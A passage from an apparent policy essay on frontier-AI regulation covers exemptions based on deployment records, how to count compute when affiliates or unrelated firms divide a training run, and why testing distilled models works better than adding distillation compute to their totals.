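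Arnold and Bernardo suggested that a model might also earn its way out of some duties if it had fallen out of use, or had not materially contributed to a specific risk after months of deployment. The second reason is weak for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance each month of causing one. The chance that it gets through six months without incident is

0.998^6 ≈ 98.8%,

so a clean record would hardly distinguish it from a harmless model. Direct tests that find no dangerous ability are much better grounds for an exemption. A model that has fallen out of use could also qualify, provided its weights are not public, since an attacker can revive an old open model at any time.

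### Partners, affiliates and copies

Size tests usually add affiliates together. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed such a test, which a developer would meet with either $100 million in computing costs for frontier training over 12 months or $500 million in annual AI revenue. But the divided training run described above shows that a law has to add up compute as well as money. It should also cover unrelated companies that agree to train one model in stages, which affiliate rules would miss because neither company controls the other. The simplest rule is to count all the compute used to train the finished model and give the duties to whoever did the last substantial part of the training.

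Officials would also need a way to find out about such arrangements. CSIS noted that SB 1047 placed duties on the companies that provide computing power, while SB 53 and New York's law apply only to model developers. A company that rents out chips knows how many each customer used and for how long, so its records could reveal a training run that two customers had divided between them. But the company would have to collect information about customers who have done nothing wrong.

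Distilled models can't be fixed by counting differently. Suppose the start-up trained on a trillion tokens written by a leading model with 200 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, writing them took

2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 operations.

Adding this compute would raise the start-up's total from 3 × 10^24 to only 3.4 × 10^24. Adding all the compute used to train the leading model would put the start-up over the threshold, but it would also put a tiny phone app trained on a few thousand of the same answers over it.

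Testing distilled models is more useful than adding distillation to their compute totals. A developer that distils its own model could describe both versions in one document and test each for the worst dangers. One that trains on answers from another company's model could be required to declare this and put its own model through the quick screening, whatever its size. Some developers would not admit to it, especially if they had collected the answers through fraudulent accounts. The company whose model they copied will sometimes notice, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and it has a strong incentive to tell the regulator.
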